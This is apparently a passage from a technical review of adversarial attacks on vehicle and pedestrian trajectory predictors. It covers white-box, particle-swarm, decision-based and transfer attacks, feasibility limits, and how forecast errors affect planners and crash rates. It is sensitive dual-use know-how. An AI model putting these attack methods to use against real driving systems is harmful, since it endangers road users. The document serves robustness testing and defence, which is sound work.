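Schumann and colleagues measured acceleration directly, using left-turn data with positions 0.1 s apart. The table shows test-set averages for attacks that maximise ADE and compare each altered position with the original position at the same moment.

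| What the attack changes | Largest displacement | Acceleration | ADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.51 m/s² | 0.115 m |
| Positions | 0.77 m | 53.4 m/s² | 4.05 m |
| Positions, within statistical limits | 0.71 m | 49.4 m/s² | 3.07 m |
| Acceleration and curvature | 0.84 m | 1.66 m/s² | 1.03 m |
| Acceleration and curvature, with the future path also limited | 0.15 m | 0.90 m/s² | 0.25 m |

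The control-action attack moved the car further than the position attack did, with about a thirtieth of the acceleration. Across all objectives, position attacks needed average accelerations of 36 to 56 m/s², and statistical limits only reduced this to 36 to 49 m/s². Position offsets of about 12 cm, which are typical of these attacks, can produce such accelerations because they add 48 m/s² when they alternate in direction.

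The study also reports average curvatures of at least 20 per metre for both kinds of position attack, which means a turning radius of 5 cm or less. This is weaker evidence because curvature is the change in heading per metre travelled, so a nearly stationary car whose position jitters by a few centimetres can have a very high curvature. The altered car either turned left or waited at the crossing, so waiting cars may account for some of the extreme values. The acceleration figures do not have this problem and are enough to show that no driver could reproduce the paths.

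Requiring realistic paths greatly weakened the attack here, but not in the roundabout tests in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*. In those tests, control-action attacks still raised the error of Trajectron++ to almost 5 m.

### The dispute over statistical limits

The case against statistical limits comes from two datasets with different problems. Cao and colleagues point out that nuScenes contains accelerations of more than 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can reach. These values show that the data are noisy, but the attack's limits were set at three standard deviations from the mean, not at the largest recorded value. Noise still widens those limits by increasing the standard deviation, but how much depends on how common the noise is.

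The left-turn data are a harsher test of the statistics-based limits, because the attack averaged 36 m/s² there, so its limits must be at least that wide. If the limits are three standard deviations from a mean near zero, the standard deviation must be at least about 12 m/s², even though the tested cars averaged 0.51 m/s² before the attack. A few extreme events could make the standard deviation that large. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that the recordings include several crashes, with accelerations and curvatures outside normal driving, and say that this limits their conclusions about the statistics-based attack.

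They blame its failure mainly on absolute limits, which restrict the final acceleration but not how much the attack changes it. If the limit is 40 m/s², the attack can make a car cruising at steady speed suddenly brake at 39 m/s². Their own method prevents this by also limiting the change to 2 m/s². For the absolute limit, they suggest a quantile of the data, which a handful of crashes would barely affect.

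The time between positions probably explains much of the disagreement as well. Zhang and colleagues tested their attack at intervals of 0.2 s and 0.5 s. At 0.5 s, alternating offsets of 12 cm add only 1.9 m/s², which any car can manage. The same method can therefore produce mostly drivable paths on one dataset and impossible ones on another. Before using statistical limits, I would print them and compare them with what a real vehicle can do.

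In *DTP-Attack*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) object to any fixed limits, arguing that they trap the search in poor solutions and that one set cannot suit both motorways and city junctions. Their attack looks for the history closest to the original that still misleads the predictor, and they expect a close path to be realistic.

The ±0.2 m example shows why that expectation fails at short intervals. It is more reasonable at the 0.5 s intervals Li and colleagues used, but they still count an attack as successful only if the path passes a vehicle-dynamics check. Their attempts to make a car seem about to turn or change speed succeeded 41% to 81% of the time. Since the search keeps only histories that mislead the predictor, many of the failures may be paths that failed the vehicle check. Li and colleagues do not report these separately from attempts that failed to mislead the predictor.

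*SA-Attack* (2024), which supplied the vehicle model for that check, first searches without limits for a path shape that misleads the predictor. It then generates a path with continuous curvature, so that the steering never jumps, and uses the recorded future to smooth the join between the altered history and what follows.

### S-ATTack on smoothed pedestrian paths

A vehicle model doesn't suit pedestrians, who can step sideways or stop almost at once. To test whether S-ATTack depends on jagged histories, Saadatnejad and colleagues smoothed each history by fitting a fourth-order polynomial before giving it to D-Pool. Such a curve has too few bends to follow a zigzag through nine points.

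With the filter, the collision rate under attack fell from 88.0% to 61.6%. When the researchers adapted the attack to the filter by smoothing the perturbation after every step of the search, the rate rose to 72.0%. The 72.0% rate is the right measure of the filter, because an attacker who knows about the filter can plan for it. The paper doesn't give a rate for smoothing without an attack, so the number of new collisions is unknown.

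Smoothing barely reduces changes to the last point, on which the predictors depend most, and this helps explain why it did not stop the attack. A least-squares fit of this order to nine evenly spaced points keeps about 42% of a change to the middle point but 96% of a change to the last one, so a 0.2 m shift of the last point still moves the smoothed path there by 0.19 m.

S-ATTack can therefore cause most of its collisions without jagged paths. But a smooth path may still be impossible for a person to walk, and the experiment did not check speeds or accelerations.

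### When the recorded future no longer fits

Most tests alter a car's past path and then compare the new forecast with the future in the original recording. That comparison is fair only if the car could still reach the recorded future from its altered past, so a test can be misleading even when the altered path is drivable.

A car travelling at 10 m/s that stops within the next 10 m must brake at 5 m/s². If positions are 0.1 s apart and an attack moves the last observed one 0.2 m forward and the one before it 0.2 m back, the car appears to be moving at 14 m/s. Stopping in 10 m would then take 9.8 m/s², about the most that good tyres can provide on a dry road. If the predictor forecasts that the car will overshoot, the forecast is probably correct for the perturbed path, but the test counts the difference from the recorded stop as an error.

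Schumann and colleagues make the same argument about the left turn, so they also required some of their attacks to find a drivable future path within 0.9 m of the original. These attacks change the controls for both the past and the future.

The study applies the 0.9 m limit in two ways. The time-specific limit compares positions at the same moment, so a car that is on its original path but 0.5 m ahead of schedule counts as having deviated by 0.5 m. The trajectory-specific limit uses the shortest distance to the original path, so the same car's deviation is zero. The future path only has to meet the looser second limit, because a car that turns slightly early or late is still making the same turn.

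In the table of left-turn results, the requirement cut the error from 1.03 m to 0.25 m. It also limited the attack to smaller changes, reducing the largest displacement in the history from 0.84 m to 0.15 m. Some of the paths it ruled out may have been fair tests, so the 0.78 m drop in error may not have come entirely from removing invalid paths.

The study measures the 0.25 m figure against the recorded future, not the drivable future that the attack found. Those two paths may be up to 0.9 m apart, so some of the remaining error could be movement that the predictor forecast correctly. A tester who has both paths can easily measure the error against each.

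S-ATTack is less exposed to this objection because it compares two forecasts and never uses the recorded future. It still has a related weakness, because a forecast collision is correct if the altered history leaves two people too little time to avoid each other.

### What to report about feasibility

A report on an attack should include enough detail for a reader to judge whether anyone could have moved that way. For vehicles, that means:

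- **Sampling and displacement.** Give the time between positions, any smoothing of the original data, and the average and largest offset at each past step.
- **Acceleration.** Give the average, the 95th percentile and the maximum, both along and across the direction of travel, next to the same figures for the unaltered data. An average of 2 m/s² can hide a single step at 20 m/s².
- **Limits and violations.** List the actual limits and their source, and the share of altered paths that break each one. Include the share of unaltered paths that do so, since a noisy dataset may fail its own test.
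- **The last observed moment.** Give the change in apparent speed and heading, which largely determines where the car can go next.
- **The reference future.** Report how often the car could still follow the recorded future within the vehicle limits, and the error against a drivable future where the two differ.
- **Success among feasible paths.** Give the success rate before and after rejecting impossible paths. If 80 of 100 attacks succeed but 30 of those 80 need impossible motion, the rate for a hostile driver is 50%.

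For pedestrians, limits on walking speed and acceleration can replace the vehicle limits. Researchers testing the effect of tracking errors do not need drivable paths, but they should compare their offsets with the size and pattern of the tracker's real errors.

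## Attacking without the model's gradients

S-ATTack and AdvDO use the predictor's gradients, so the tester needs a working copy of the model and its parameters. Schumann and colleagues point out that companies may withhold these to protect their intellectual property. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) notes that much of the research on trajectory predictors still assumes white-box access, although most automated driving systems are black boxes to outsiders.

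### Who can see what

A developer who has the model's gradients should still run a black-box attack as a check. If that attack finds collisions that projected gradient descent missed, the gradients were misleading, perhaps because the model ignores neighbours beyond a fixed distance. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) warn in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that weak attacks have led researchers to call models robust too early.

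If an outside evaluator can submit histories and receive forecasts, they can calculate the distance between two forecasts and tell whether an attempt came closer to a collision. An evaluator who receives only a pass or fail can't tell which failed attempt came closer. With a threshold of γ = 0.2 m, an attempt that leaves a gap of 2 m and one that leaves 0.3 m both count as failures.

An adversary on the road sees only how the car behaves and can't test many histories on it as it passes. They would have to prepare the attack on a copy of the predictor or a similar model, and guess where other road users will be. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of such guesses in 75 scenes by giving the attack predicted positions for the other road users. The resulting errors were 95% as large as with the true positions, because the perturbed car's own path mattered most. Guessed positions may weaken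 a collision attack more, since it also depends on where the collision partner goes.

### Particle swarm search

Particle swarm search needs only forecasts. It keeps a group of candidate perturbations, called particles, and repeats three steps:

1. Run the predictor on each altered history and score the forecast.
2. Record the best perturbation that each particle has found, and the best that the whole group has found.
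3. Keep each particle moving in its previous direction, with random pulls towards its own best and the group's best.

Zhang and colleagues used 10 particles for 100 rounds, or about 1,000 predictor runs per attack. They gave a particle's previous movement a weight of 1.0, the pull toward its own best shift a weight of 0.5, and the pull toward the group's best a weight of 0.3. Suppose a particle's current shift in one coordinate is 0.10 m, it moved 0.02 m in the last round, its own best shift is 0.20 m, and the group's best is 0.40 m. If both random factors are 1, the next movement is 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.16 m, so the new shift is 0.26 m.

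They compared this search with projected gradient descent on three vehicle predictors, using Apolloscape, a dataset of urban traffic. The white-box attack raised the ADE from 1.97 m to 7.14 m for GRIP++, from 2.37 m to 5.64 m for FQA, and from 1.31 m to 7.11 m for Trajectron++. Particle swarm search caused very similar errors but needed somewhat larger perturbations. (The conference version of the paper labels the table of white-box errors "black box", which its own text contradicts.)

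The search works well because a history contains few numbers. Six past positions have only 12 coordinates, and limits on motion further restrict their values. A tester could estimate the gradient by shifting each coordinate slightly in turn, which takes 13 predictor runs.

Neither Cao and colleagues nor Schumann and colleagues tested particle swarm search on a predictor. Schumann and colleagues write that it can be slow and unreliable. Cao and colleagues write that black-box optimisation is slow and unreliable, but they were describing a different method, AdvSim.

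Zhang and colleagues maximised prediction error, so their experiment gives no collision rate. To look for collisions, a tester would only have to change the score to the smallest distance between the perturbed agent's forecast and any neighbour's, and minimise it.

### Searching with only a yes or no

DTP-Attack, by Li and colleagues, uses less feedback. After each attempt, the search learns only whether the forecast met a goal, such as lying on average more than 2 m to the left of the car's true path. The method adapts the Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues developed for image classifiers. It starts with a large perturbation that works and then shrinks it:

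1. Try random histories until one meets the goal.
2. Move that history back towards the original, stopping while it still meets the goal.
3. Take a random sideways step that keeps the distance from the original about the same. If the goal is no longer met, try a smaller step.
4. Step towards the original again, with a smaller step if the goal is no longer met.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the forward steps become negligible or the search reaches 1,000 rounds.

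The sideways steps let the search find points on the boundary between success and failure that are closer to the original. Suppose an attack can change two coordinates by a and b metres, and succeeds whenever a + 2b is at least 1. The search starts at a = 1, b = 0, which is on the boundary and 1 m from the original. A sideways step to b = 0.2 raises a + 2b to 1.4, so the search can shrink both offsets proportionally until it is 1 again. That leaves a = 0.71 and b = 0.14, only 0.73 m from the original. Further rounds approach the nearest successful point, a = 0.2 and b = 0.4, which is 0.45 m from the original.

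In one run that Li and colleagues show, the perturbation fell from 9.48 m to 1.20 m after 24 queries and to 0.29 m after 2,007. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that the Boundary Attack may need hundreds of thousands of updates on images.

The experiments still required full forecasts, because Li and colleagues calculated each yes or no from the predicted path and the car's true future. The search itself used only the yes or no, so an evaluator who receives only verdicts could run it too. If the predictor samples randomly, a history at the boundary between success and failure, where the search ends, may succeed on one run and fail on the next. The evaluator should therefore test the final history several times.

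### What DTP-Attack achieved

Li and colleagues tested GRIP++ and Trajectron++ on 100 random scenes from each of two datasets. The success rates measure how often an attack made a car seem about to turn or change speed, which required shifting its predicted path by an average of 2 m sideways or 3 m lengthwise. The errors and perturbation sizes come from separate attacks meant to reduce prediction accuracy.

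| Predictor | Data | Wrong-manoeuvre success | ADE before / after | Perturbation size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP++ | nuScenes | 81% | 4.34 / 8.27 m | 0.21 m |
| GRIP++ | Apolloscape | 76% | 1.66 / 4.68 m | 0.29 m |
| Trajectron++ | nuScenes | 78% | 3.84 / 8.15 m | 0.12 m |
| Trajectron++ | Apolloscape | 80% | 1.00 / 4.23 m | 0.36 m |
| Trajectron++ with map | nuScenes | 41% | 1.99 / 4.05 m | 0.45 m |

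Each rate comes from 100 scenes, so the four between 76% and 81% are too close to rank the models. The 41% rate is clearly lower, which suggests that a map helps.

The attack raised ADE by a factor of 1.9 to 4.2, but these factors depend heavily on the goals Li and colleagues set. It searches for the smallest change that meets the goal, so the final error tends to be just above the goal. The ADE goal was 7.5 m on nuScenes and 3.5 m on Apolloscape. The map version's ADE of 4.05 m is well below the 7.5 m goal, so many of those searches probably failed.

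The sizes are also uncertain. Li and colleagues call them mean squared errors but give them in metres. If they are squared distances, 0.45 corresponds to a typical offset of 0.67 m. In the abstract, they also apply the 0.45 m limit to the wrong-manoeuvre attacks, but their table of sizes covers only the attacks on accuracy.

Li and colleagues report that DTP-Attack outperformed particle swarm search, but the comparison may have favoured their method. They ran DTP-Attack first and restricted the other methods to the perturbation sizes it had found. They also describe a budget of 1,000 queries per method, but the run they illustrate used 2,007. Each round needs at least two queries, so 1,000 rounds would use at least 2,000. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of queries and compare them at several fixed limits on perturbation size (ε).

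### What a collision criterion would need

DTP-Attack was designed to make models predict wrong manoeuvres and produce larger errors, not to make them predict collisions. Its success rates of 41% to 81% don't measure how often it could cause a predicted collision, because a forecast that moves 2 m to the left may cross the ego vehicle's path or miss everyone.

Brendel and colleagues write that the Boundary Attack accepts any criterion, provided the search can find a starting point that meets it, so the goal could be a collision. The tester would have to choose the possible collision partners, decide whether to use their forecasts or their true paths, and define what counts as contact. The criterion would be met whenever the perturbed agent's forecast touched one of those paths at the same future step.

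Finding a history that meets the attacker's goal by random search is harder when the goal is a collision. Suppose a neighbour moves alongside the perturbed agent, 3 m to its left, and random histories shift the forecast by anything from 10 m left to 10 m right with equal probability. If the goal is to shift the forecast more than 2 m left, 40% of the histories succeed. Only 2% cause a collision with γ = 0.2 m, because the shift must be between 2.8 m and 3.2 m left. When paths cross, the agent must also be forecast to reach the crossing point at the same time as the neighbour.

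Each neighbour and future step can also have a separate set of successful histories. A search that starts with one collision may never reach an easier one, because the model forecasts no collision for the histories in between and the search rejects them. Nobody has measured how much these problems would lower the success rate. A tester with access to forecasts could find several collisions with particle swarm search, then use DTP-Attack's steps to shrink each perturbation.

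Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) provide the closest evidence in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*. They altered the perception data that vehicles share with one another and counted how often the predicted distance between another vehicle and the ego vehicle fell below 3 m, close enough to trigger emergency braking. On simulated data, this happened in 25% to 46% of cases when the attack used the predictor's gradients, and in 19% to 28% when it used gradients estimated from the predictor's outputs. Attacks that use only outputs can therefore bring vehicles' predicted paths dangerously close, but a predicted distance below 3 m does not necessarily mean a collision.

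### Does a nearby path stay realistic?

DTP-Attack sets no motion limits during the search. Li and colleagues rely on closeness to the original path to keep the motion realistic, and the perturbation sizes in their table allow a rough check of whether it does. At the datasets' interval of 0.5 s, alternating offsets of 0.12 m, the smallest size, add only 1.9 m/s² of acceleration. Offsets of 0.45 m, the largest, add 7.2 m/s², close to the deceleration in an emergency stop.

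Staying close to the original path therefore limits the acceleration but does not make the new path realistic. A steady sideways shift and a zigzag of the same size are equally far from the original, so closeness does not favor the smooth one. If the zigzag can mislead the predictor with slightly smaller offsets, the search will select it.

The share of DTP-Attack's paths that pass the vehicle-dynamics check would test the claim directly.

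### Trying one model's perturbations on another

A tester with no access to the target model can attack a substitute and try the resulting perturbations on the target. Saadatnejad and colleagues did this with the four predictors that share the TrajNet++ data. The table gives the share of test cases with a predicted collision. Each row is a model that received the altered histories, and each column after the first two is the model attacked to produce them.

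| Tested on | No attack | From Social-LSTM | From Social-Attention | From Social-GAN | From D-Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-LSTM | 7.8% | 89.8% | 82.7% | 85.1% | 68.3% |
| Social-Attention | 9.4% | 53.0% | 86.4% | 57.8% | 70.0% |
| Social-GAN | 13.9% | 40.8% | 59.7% | 85.0% | 84.1% |
| D-Pool | 7.3% | 88.4% | 81.3% | 55.6% | 88.0% |
| Social Force | 0% | 0.69% | 0.70% | 1.30% | 0.60% |

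Every transfer between neural networks produced collisions in at least 40% of cases, while random noise produced them in 17.6% of cases on D-Pool.

How well perturbations transfer between two models depends heavily on the direction. Perturbations from Social-GAN made Social-LSTM forecast collisions in 85.1% of cases, but those from Social-LSTM did the same to Social-GAN in only 40.8%. An evaluator who used only Social-LSTM as a substitute would have greatly overestimated Social-GAN's robustness. The best substitute for each target gave rates of 70.0% to 88.4%, so trying several is worthwhile.

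Perturbations from Social-LSTM did slightly better on D-Pool than a direct attack, with 88.4% against 88.0%. The direct search must have missed some collisions within ε, so developers should add transferred perturbations to their own tests. The result is surprising, though, because Social-LSTM's perturbations averaged only 0.031 m in the main experiment. The paper illustrates only one transfer, from D-Pool, and its perturbation averaged 0.151 m, compared with D-Pool's usual 0.042 m. If the transfer tests used larger perturbations throughout, their rates are not comparable with those of the direct attacks.

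The rule-based Social Force model stayed at or below 1.3%, so the altered histories did not make a collision unavoidable. This doesn't show that the model can withstand an attack, because Saadatnejad and colleagues never optimised a perturbation against it. Particle swarm search could do that using only the model's outputs. The model's robustness also comes with lower accuracy, as Saadatnejad and colleagues note, citing the paper that introduced Social-LSTM.

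For vehicles, the transfer results measure prediction error. Cao and colleagues calculate a transfer rate by dividing the increase in error on the target by the increase on the attacked model. The rate was at least 77% between models with the same backbone, such as AgentFormer with and without a map. If an attack added 1.56 m to the first model's ADE, a 77% transfer rate for ADE would mean it added about 1.20 m to the second's. Transfer between models with the same backbone is an easy test, because an outsider would need to know the target's architecture to choose a matching model. Cao and colleagues also report transfer between AgentFormer and Trajectron++.

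In *EL-Attack*, Bai, Tian and colleagues trained a network to generate altered histories that steer forecasts into the space ahead of the ego vehicle. They trained it against the predictor VectorNet, where it succeeded in 89.2% of tests. It also succeeded in 87.6% of tests on TNT and 41.6% on Traj-LLM, a predictor built on a language model. Their comparison with older attacks is less trustworthy, because three of the four pairs of ADE and FDE figures for the two search-based attacks exactly match figures in *AdvDO* for different predictors on a different dataset.

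### What transfer leaves unexplained

Saadatnejad and colleagues conclude that the predictors share weaknesses. They suggest this may be because the models lack any built-in tendency to avoid collisions, or because the limited training data leaves many possible histories unexplored. The Social Force result fits the first explanation but does not rule out the second, because that model's avoidance rule does not come from training data. All four networks also used the same data, so the matrix cannot show whether the weaknesses come from their designs or from gaps in what they learned.

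The same perturbations may work on several networks simply because a small change to the last few positions can make a pedestrian appear to be heading towards a neighbour. Any predictor that continues the apparent motion will then move the forecast that way. The networks' shared weakness would be failing to steer the two people apart afterwards. A tester could check this by running the same perturbed histories through a constant-velocity predictor. If it forecasts most of the same collisions, the perturbations work mainly by changing the apparent direction or speed. If it forecasts few of them, the networks share a less obvious flaw.

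An attack can also transfer well because the target model is sensitive to almost any disturbance. Zhang, Zhang and Mao found that perturbations optimised for GRIP++ brought the predicted distance below 3 m in 38% to 50% of cases on Trajectron++. With two of the three perception systems tested, this happened more often than on GRIP++ itself. They attribute this to the way Trajectron++ carries noise into its long-range forecasts. A comparison with random perturbations of the same size would show how much of the effect depends on the attack.

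*Off the Rails* (2026) tested camera perturbations on four planners that work directly from images, and found almost no transfer between different architectures and only partial transfer within one family. Perturbations transfer more easily between trajectory predictors, possibly because past positions have the same meaning in all of them.

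## From a wrong prediction to a crash

Because a trajectory predictor doesn't control the vehicle, an altered history can cause a crash only if the wrong forecast changes the ego vehicle's plan, the vehicle carries out enough of that plan, and neither the vehicle nor the drivers around it can correct the mistake in time. Most attack studies measure only the error in the forecast. A few also measure how that error affects planning, and the effects they report are much less dramatic than the prediction errors.

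### Where the error can be absorbed

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s and another car is about to stop across its lane, 40 m ahead, but an attack makes the predictor forecast a clear lane. If the ego vehicle predicts and replans every 0.5 s, it travels 7.5 m on each wrong forecast. Braking at 6 m/s² takes 19 m, so the vehicle can act on two wrong forecasts in a row and still stop in time, but not on three. If it brakes at 8 m/s², it can still stop after three.

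Automatic emergency braking can help because it usually responds to an obstacle's measured distance and closing speed, which a wrong forecast doesn't change, but it may have little time to act. The false-negative attack in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* still deceived the predictor 1.2 s before a potential collision. A vehicle travelling at 15 m/s covers 18 m in that time and needs 14 m to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s², which leaves about a quarter of a second to react.

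When a predictor falsely forecasts a collision, the braking itself is the hazard. If one wrong forecast makes the ego vehicle brake at 8 m/s² for 0.5 s, the vehicle loses 4 m/s before the next forecast can correct the error. Whether this leads to a crash depends mainly on the driver behind.

Repeated prediction also makes the attack harder. Each altered position stays in the history for several predictions and is one step older in each, so an offset that misleads one forecast may not mislead the next. Zhang and colleagues measured this on Apolloscape, where three seconds contain six predictions. An attack on a single prediction raised ADE by 239% on average, and 54% of the deviations it caused exceeded half a lane width (1.85 m). When one altered path had to mislead all six predictions, the average increase fell to 142% and the share of deviations above half a lane width fell to 22%.

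Some prediction errors don't affect the ego vehicle's plan, so Cao and colleagues also weighted each error by how strongly the forecast affects the vehicle's planning cost. AdvDO, their attack that stays within a vehicle's physical limits, raised the unweighted average displacement error (ADE) of four predictor versions by 70% to 85%, but the weighted ADE by 40% to 53%.

### AdvDO with two planners

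Cao and colleagues then fed the attacked predictions to two planners and simulated the drive. The rule-based planner is limited to paths along the centre of a lane, so it stays on the road but cannot dodge an oncoming car. The other planner samples paths from a lattice, a grid of possible routes that follows the road's curves. It uses model-predictive control (MPC) to search for the acceleration and steering with the lowest total penalty over the next few seconds.

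In the open-loop test, the ego vehicle made one 6-second plan and followed it to the end. In the closed-loop test, it replanned every 0.5 s. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths in both tests.

| Planner | Outcome under attack | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Collision | 26 of 150 (17%) | 12 of 150 (8%) |
| MPC | Collision | 10 of 150 (7%) | 7 of 150 (5%) |
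| MPC | Left the road | 43 of 150 (29%) | 23 of 150 (15%) |

The MPC planner collided less often than the rule-based planner in both tests. The open-loop difference is too large to be chance, but the closed-loop difference, 7 collisions against 12, could be. The rule-based planner never left the road, whereas the MPC planner did so far more often than it collided. Depending on how many scenes had both outcomes, the MPC planner failed in 43 to 53 open-loop scenes, compared with 26 for the rule-based planner, and in 23 to 30 closed-loop scenes, compared with 12. Counting only collisions would therefore make the MPC planner look safer, although it failed in more scenes.

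The closed-loop test needed a different attack, because misleading one prediction would affect only one plan. AdvDO searched for a single drivable path that misled six consecutive predictions, by adding up their losses. For a predictor that receives four past positions, that path is ten positions long. Because the losses are summed, a path that badly misleads three predictions can score better than one that slightly misleads all six. The path that misleads all six might be more dangerous for a planner that recovers as soon as it gets one good forecast.

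The rule-based planner had 54% fewer collisions in closed loop than in open loop, and the MPC planner had 30% fewer. Replanning probably explains part of this, but the attack also had a harder task. To separate the two effects, a tester could run the open-loop attack path against a planner that replans. If collisions fell from 26 to 5 in that run and the six-prediction attack raised them to 12, replanning would be very effective against a simple attack and less effective against one designed for replanning.

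These counts don't give an upper limit on the danger either, because AdvDO maximised prediction error and did not target the ego vehicle's plan. An attack that directly optimised the planner's response might cause more crashes.

Cao and colleagues illustrate two of the collisions. In one, the ego vehicle plans around a wrong forecast and has a side collision with another vehicle. In the other, a wrong forecast makes it stop, and another vehicle hits it from behind. The second collision is much harder to interpret, because the other vehicles in the simulation could not brake.

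### How often do the planners crash without an attack?

The AdvDO study doesn't report how often either planner collided or left the road with unaltered histories, so we can't tell how many of the failures the attack caused. For example, if the MPC planner would have left the road in 20 closed-loop scenes without the attack, the attack added only three.

This is a realistic concern, because planners in simulation often crash with no attacker present. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four planners in simulations reconstructed from real drives. Unlike AdvDO's planners, these work directly from camera images, and one also uses lidar data. With recorded traffic and no attack, they caused a collision in 113 of 656 runs, or 17%, which equals the highest collision rate in the AdvDO table.

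*Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, offers indirect evidence that the predictor affects whether the car crashes. The researchers attacked AgentFormer in a closed loop with the same type of MPC planner, shifting past positions by up to 1 m. The ordinary model led to 10 collision cases. A version trained to resist attacks avoided all 10, so a crash was not inevitable in those scenes. But the study doesn't give the number of scenes tested or a result without an attack. If the researchers picked the 10 cases because the ordinary model crashed in them, almost any other model would do better on them.

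### Other drivers who cannot react

Replaying recorded traffic is simple and keeps every vehicle's path realistic as long as the ego vehicle drives as the original car did. If the ego vehicle slows down or swerves when the original car did not, the other vehicles' recorded paths no longer make sense.

Suppose the ego vehicle and a car 15 m behind it are both travelling at 10 m/s. A false alarm makes the ego vehicle brake at 8 m/s², and it stops after 6 m. A follower that replays its recorded motion continues at 10 m/s and hits the ego vehicle about two seconds after the braking began. A human driver who reacts after 1 s and brakes at 6 m/s² stops 3 m short of the ego vehicle. If the driver takes 1.5 s to react, the cars collide at about 5 m/s. Replay therefore produces a full-speed crash after every such stop, although the real outcome depends on the gap and the driver's reaction time.

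The AETHER experiment measured how large this effect can be. Li and colleagues ran the same scenes twice, once with replayed vehicles and once with vehicles that followed their recorded paths but braked when something blocked them. They held the ego vehicle at fault for a collision unless it was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind.

| Collisions in 656 paired runs | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
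|---|---|---|
| Not the ego vehicle's fault | 195 | 9 |
| The ego vehicle's fault | 113 | 139 |

Almost all the collisions that were not the ego vehicle's fault disappeared when the traffic could react. When the traffic only replayed its recorded motion, 98% of these collisions were rear-end collisions, and only 6% came after braking harder than 4 m/s². An ego vehicle can therefore get hit just by driving more slowly than the car that made the recording.

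Li and colleagues also conclude that replay undercounts the collisions the ego vehicle causes. The increase from 113 to 139 is consistent with this but is not statistically significant. They did not check whether their reactive vehicles brake as real drivers do. A simulated follower that always detects the ego vehicle and can brake at up to 9 m/s² may avoid crashes that a real driver would not.

An attack that causes a false alarm can make the car brake needlessly and be hit from behind, and replay is least reliable for this kind of collision. The AdvDO study doesn't divide its 12 and 7 closed-loop collisions by type or fault. Reactive traffic might remove nearly all of them if most were rear-end collisions, like one of the study's examples, but might hardly change the totals if most were side collisions, like the other.

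### Hard braking in the case studies of Zhang and colleagues

Zhang and colleagues examined three driving situations in detail, all using the predictor GRIP++ and recorded traffic from Apolloscape. They worked out the ego vehicle's response from the planning rules in Baidu Apollo, an open-source automated driving system.

In the first, another car drives straight ahead in the lane beside the ego vehicle. Moving its past positions by at most 0.5 m makes the predictor forecast a change into the ego vehicle's lane. The forecast's average sideways error rises from 0.18 m to 1.27 m, and the planning rules require braking at 12 m/s² to stay behind the point where the paths cross. This is more than the driving software allows in normal driving and more than ordinary tyres can provide on a dry road. A real car would brake as hard as it could and stop later than planned. Since the other car is not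 actually changing lanes, stopping late does no harm, and the risk is that a vehicle behind hits the ego vehicle.

In the second case, the other car does change lanes, and the attack hides it. The average error to the right doubles from 0.61 m to 1.22 m, and the ego vehicle detects the lane change 2.5 s later than it would without the attack. At 15 m/s, it would travel 37.5 m in that time.

In the third, a car about 10 m ahead moves at a nearly constant speed. The attack makes it appear to be slowing down, which increases the average error towards the rear from 0.22 m to 2.99 m. At one point the predicted path is half as long as before, and the planning rules make the ego vehicle slow down.

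Zhang and colleagues write that these errors could lead to collisions, but the three cases show only a braking demand, a late warning and a loss of speed. They also reproduced a false lane-change forecast with Apollo 6.0 in a driving simulator. The Apollo car braked, which confirms that a complete driving system can act on a wrong forecast. They don't report how hard it braked or whether a following car could have stopped.

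The cases also cast doubt on the same paper's rule of thumb that an average deviation of more than 1.85 m is likely to affect driving. The two sideways errors were only 1.27 m and 1.22 m, but one required an emergency stop and the other delayed the warning by seconds.

### Errors that enter through sensing

The attacks above assume that someone drives the altered path. Yu and colleagues instead studied interference with lidar sensing, which made the ego vehicle record false positions and headings for a parked car. The predictor then forecast that the parked car would move.

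The experiment used 50 nuScenes scenes, chosen by hand to fit this situation, and measured the effect on both the forecast and the plan. The table compares errors in a single recorded moment with errors lasting several consecutive moments. The overlap rate, which the paper calls a collision rate, is the share of scenes in which the two vehicles' outlines overlap at a future step.

| | Distance from forecast to the ego vehicle's original plan | Change in the ego vehicle's plan | Overlap rate |
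|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 8.86 m | 0 | 0% |
| Error in one moment | 7.21 m | 1.19 m | 42% |
| Errors over several moments | 6.44 m | 2.39 m | 64% |
| Errors over several moments, tested on AgentFormer | 7.70 m | 1.71 m | 26% |

The change in the plan is the most useful of the three measurements because it shows that the error passed through tracking and prediction and altered the ego vehicle's plan. Sustained errors also kept their effect as the vehicle replanned. Over four consecutive predictions, they changed the plan by an average of 2.94 m, compared with 1.86 m for the single-moment attack, and the overlap rate averaged 53%, compared with 26%. Repeated prediction is therefore a weaker safeguard when the disturbance lasts as long as the history.

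The 64% is the rate of overlaps calculated from future positions, not a crash rate. The paper doesn't describe a simulation in which the ego vehicle drives on while the traffic responds, or specify whether the overlap involves the ego vehicle's original or revised plan. Since the parked car doesn't move and no overlaps occurred without interference, most of the overlaps are probably false alarms, in which the forecast path enters the space that the ego vehicle planned to use.

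A larger change in the plan did not always come with more overlaps. On AgentFormer, the sustained attack changed the plan more than the single-moment attack did (1.71 m against 1.44 m), but had a slightly lower overlap rate (26% against 28%). The average change in metres does not show whether the planner responded to a false alarm by braking gently, stopping hard or swerving.

### What would establish a hazard for the vehicle?

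To show that a weakness in the predictor can cause a crash, a tester has to rule out the other explanations. Four closed-loop runs of each scene would do most of the work:

1. Use the original history.
2. Use the attacked history.
3. Use a history with random offsets of the same size.
4. Use the attacked history again, but give the planner the perturbed car's true future instead of the forecast.

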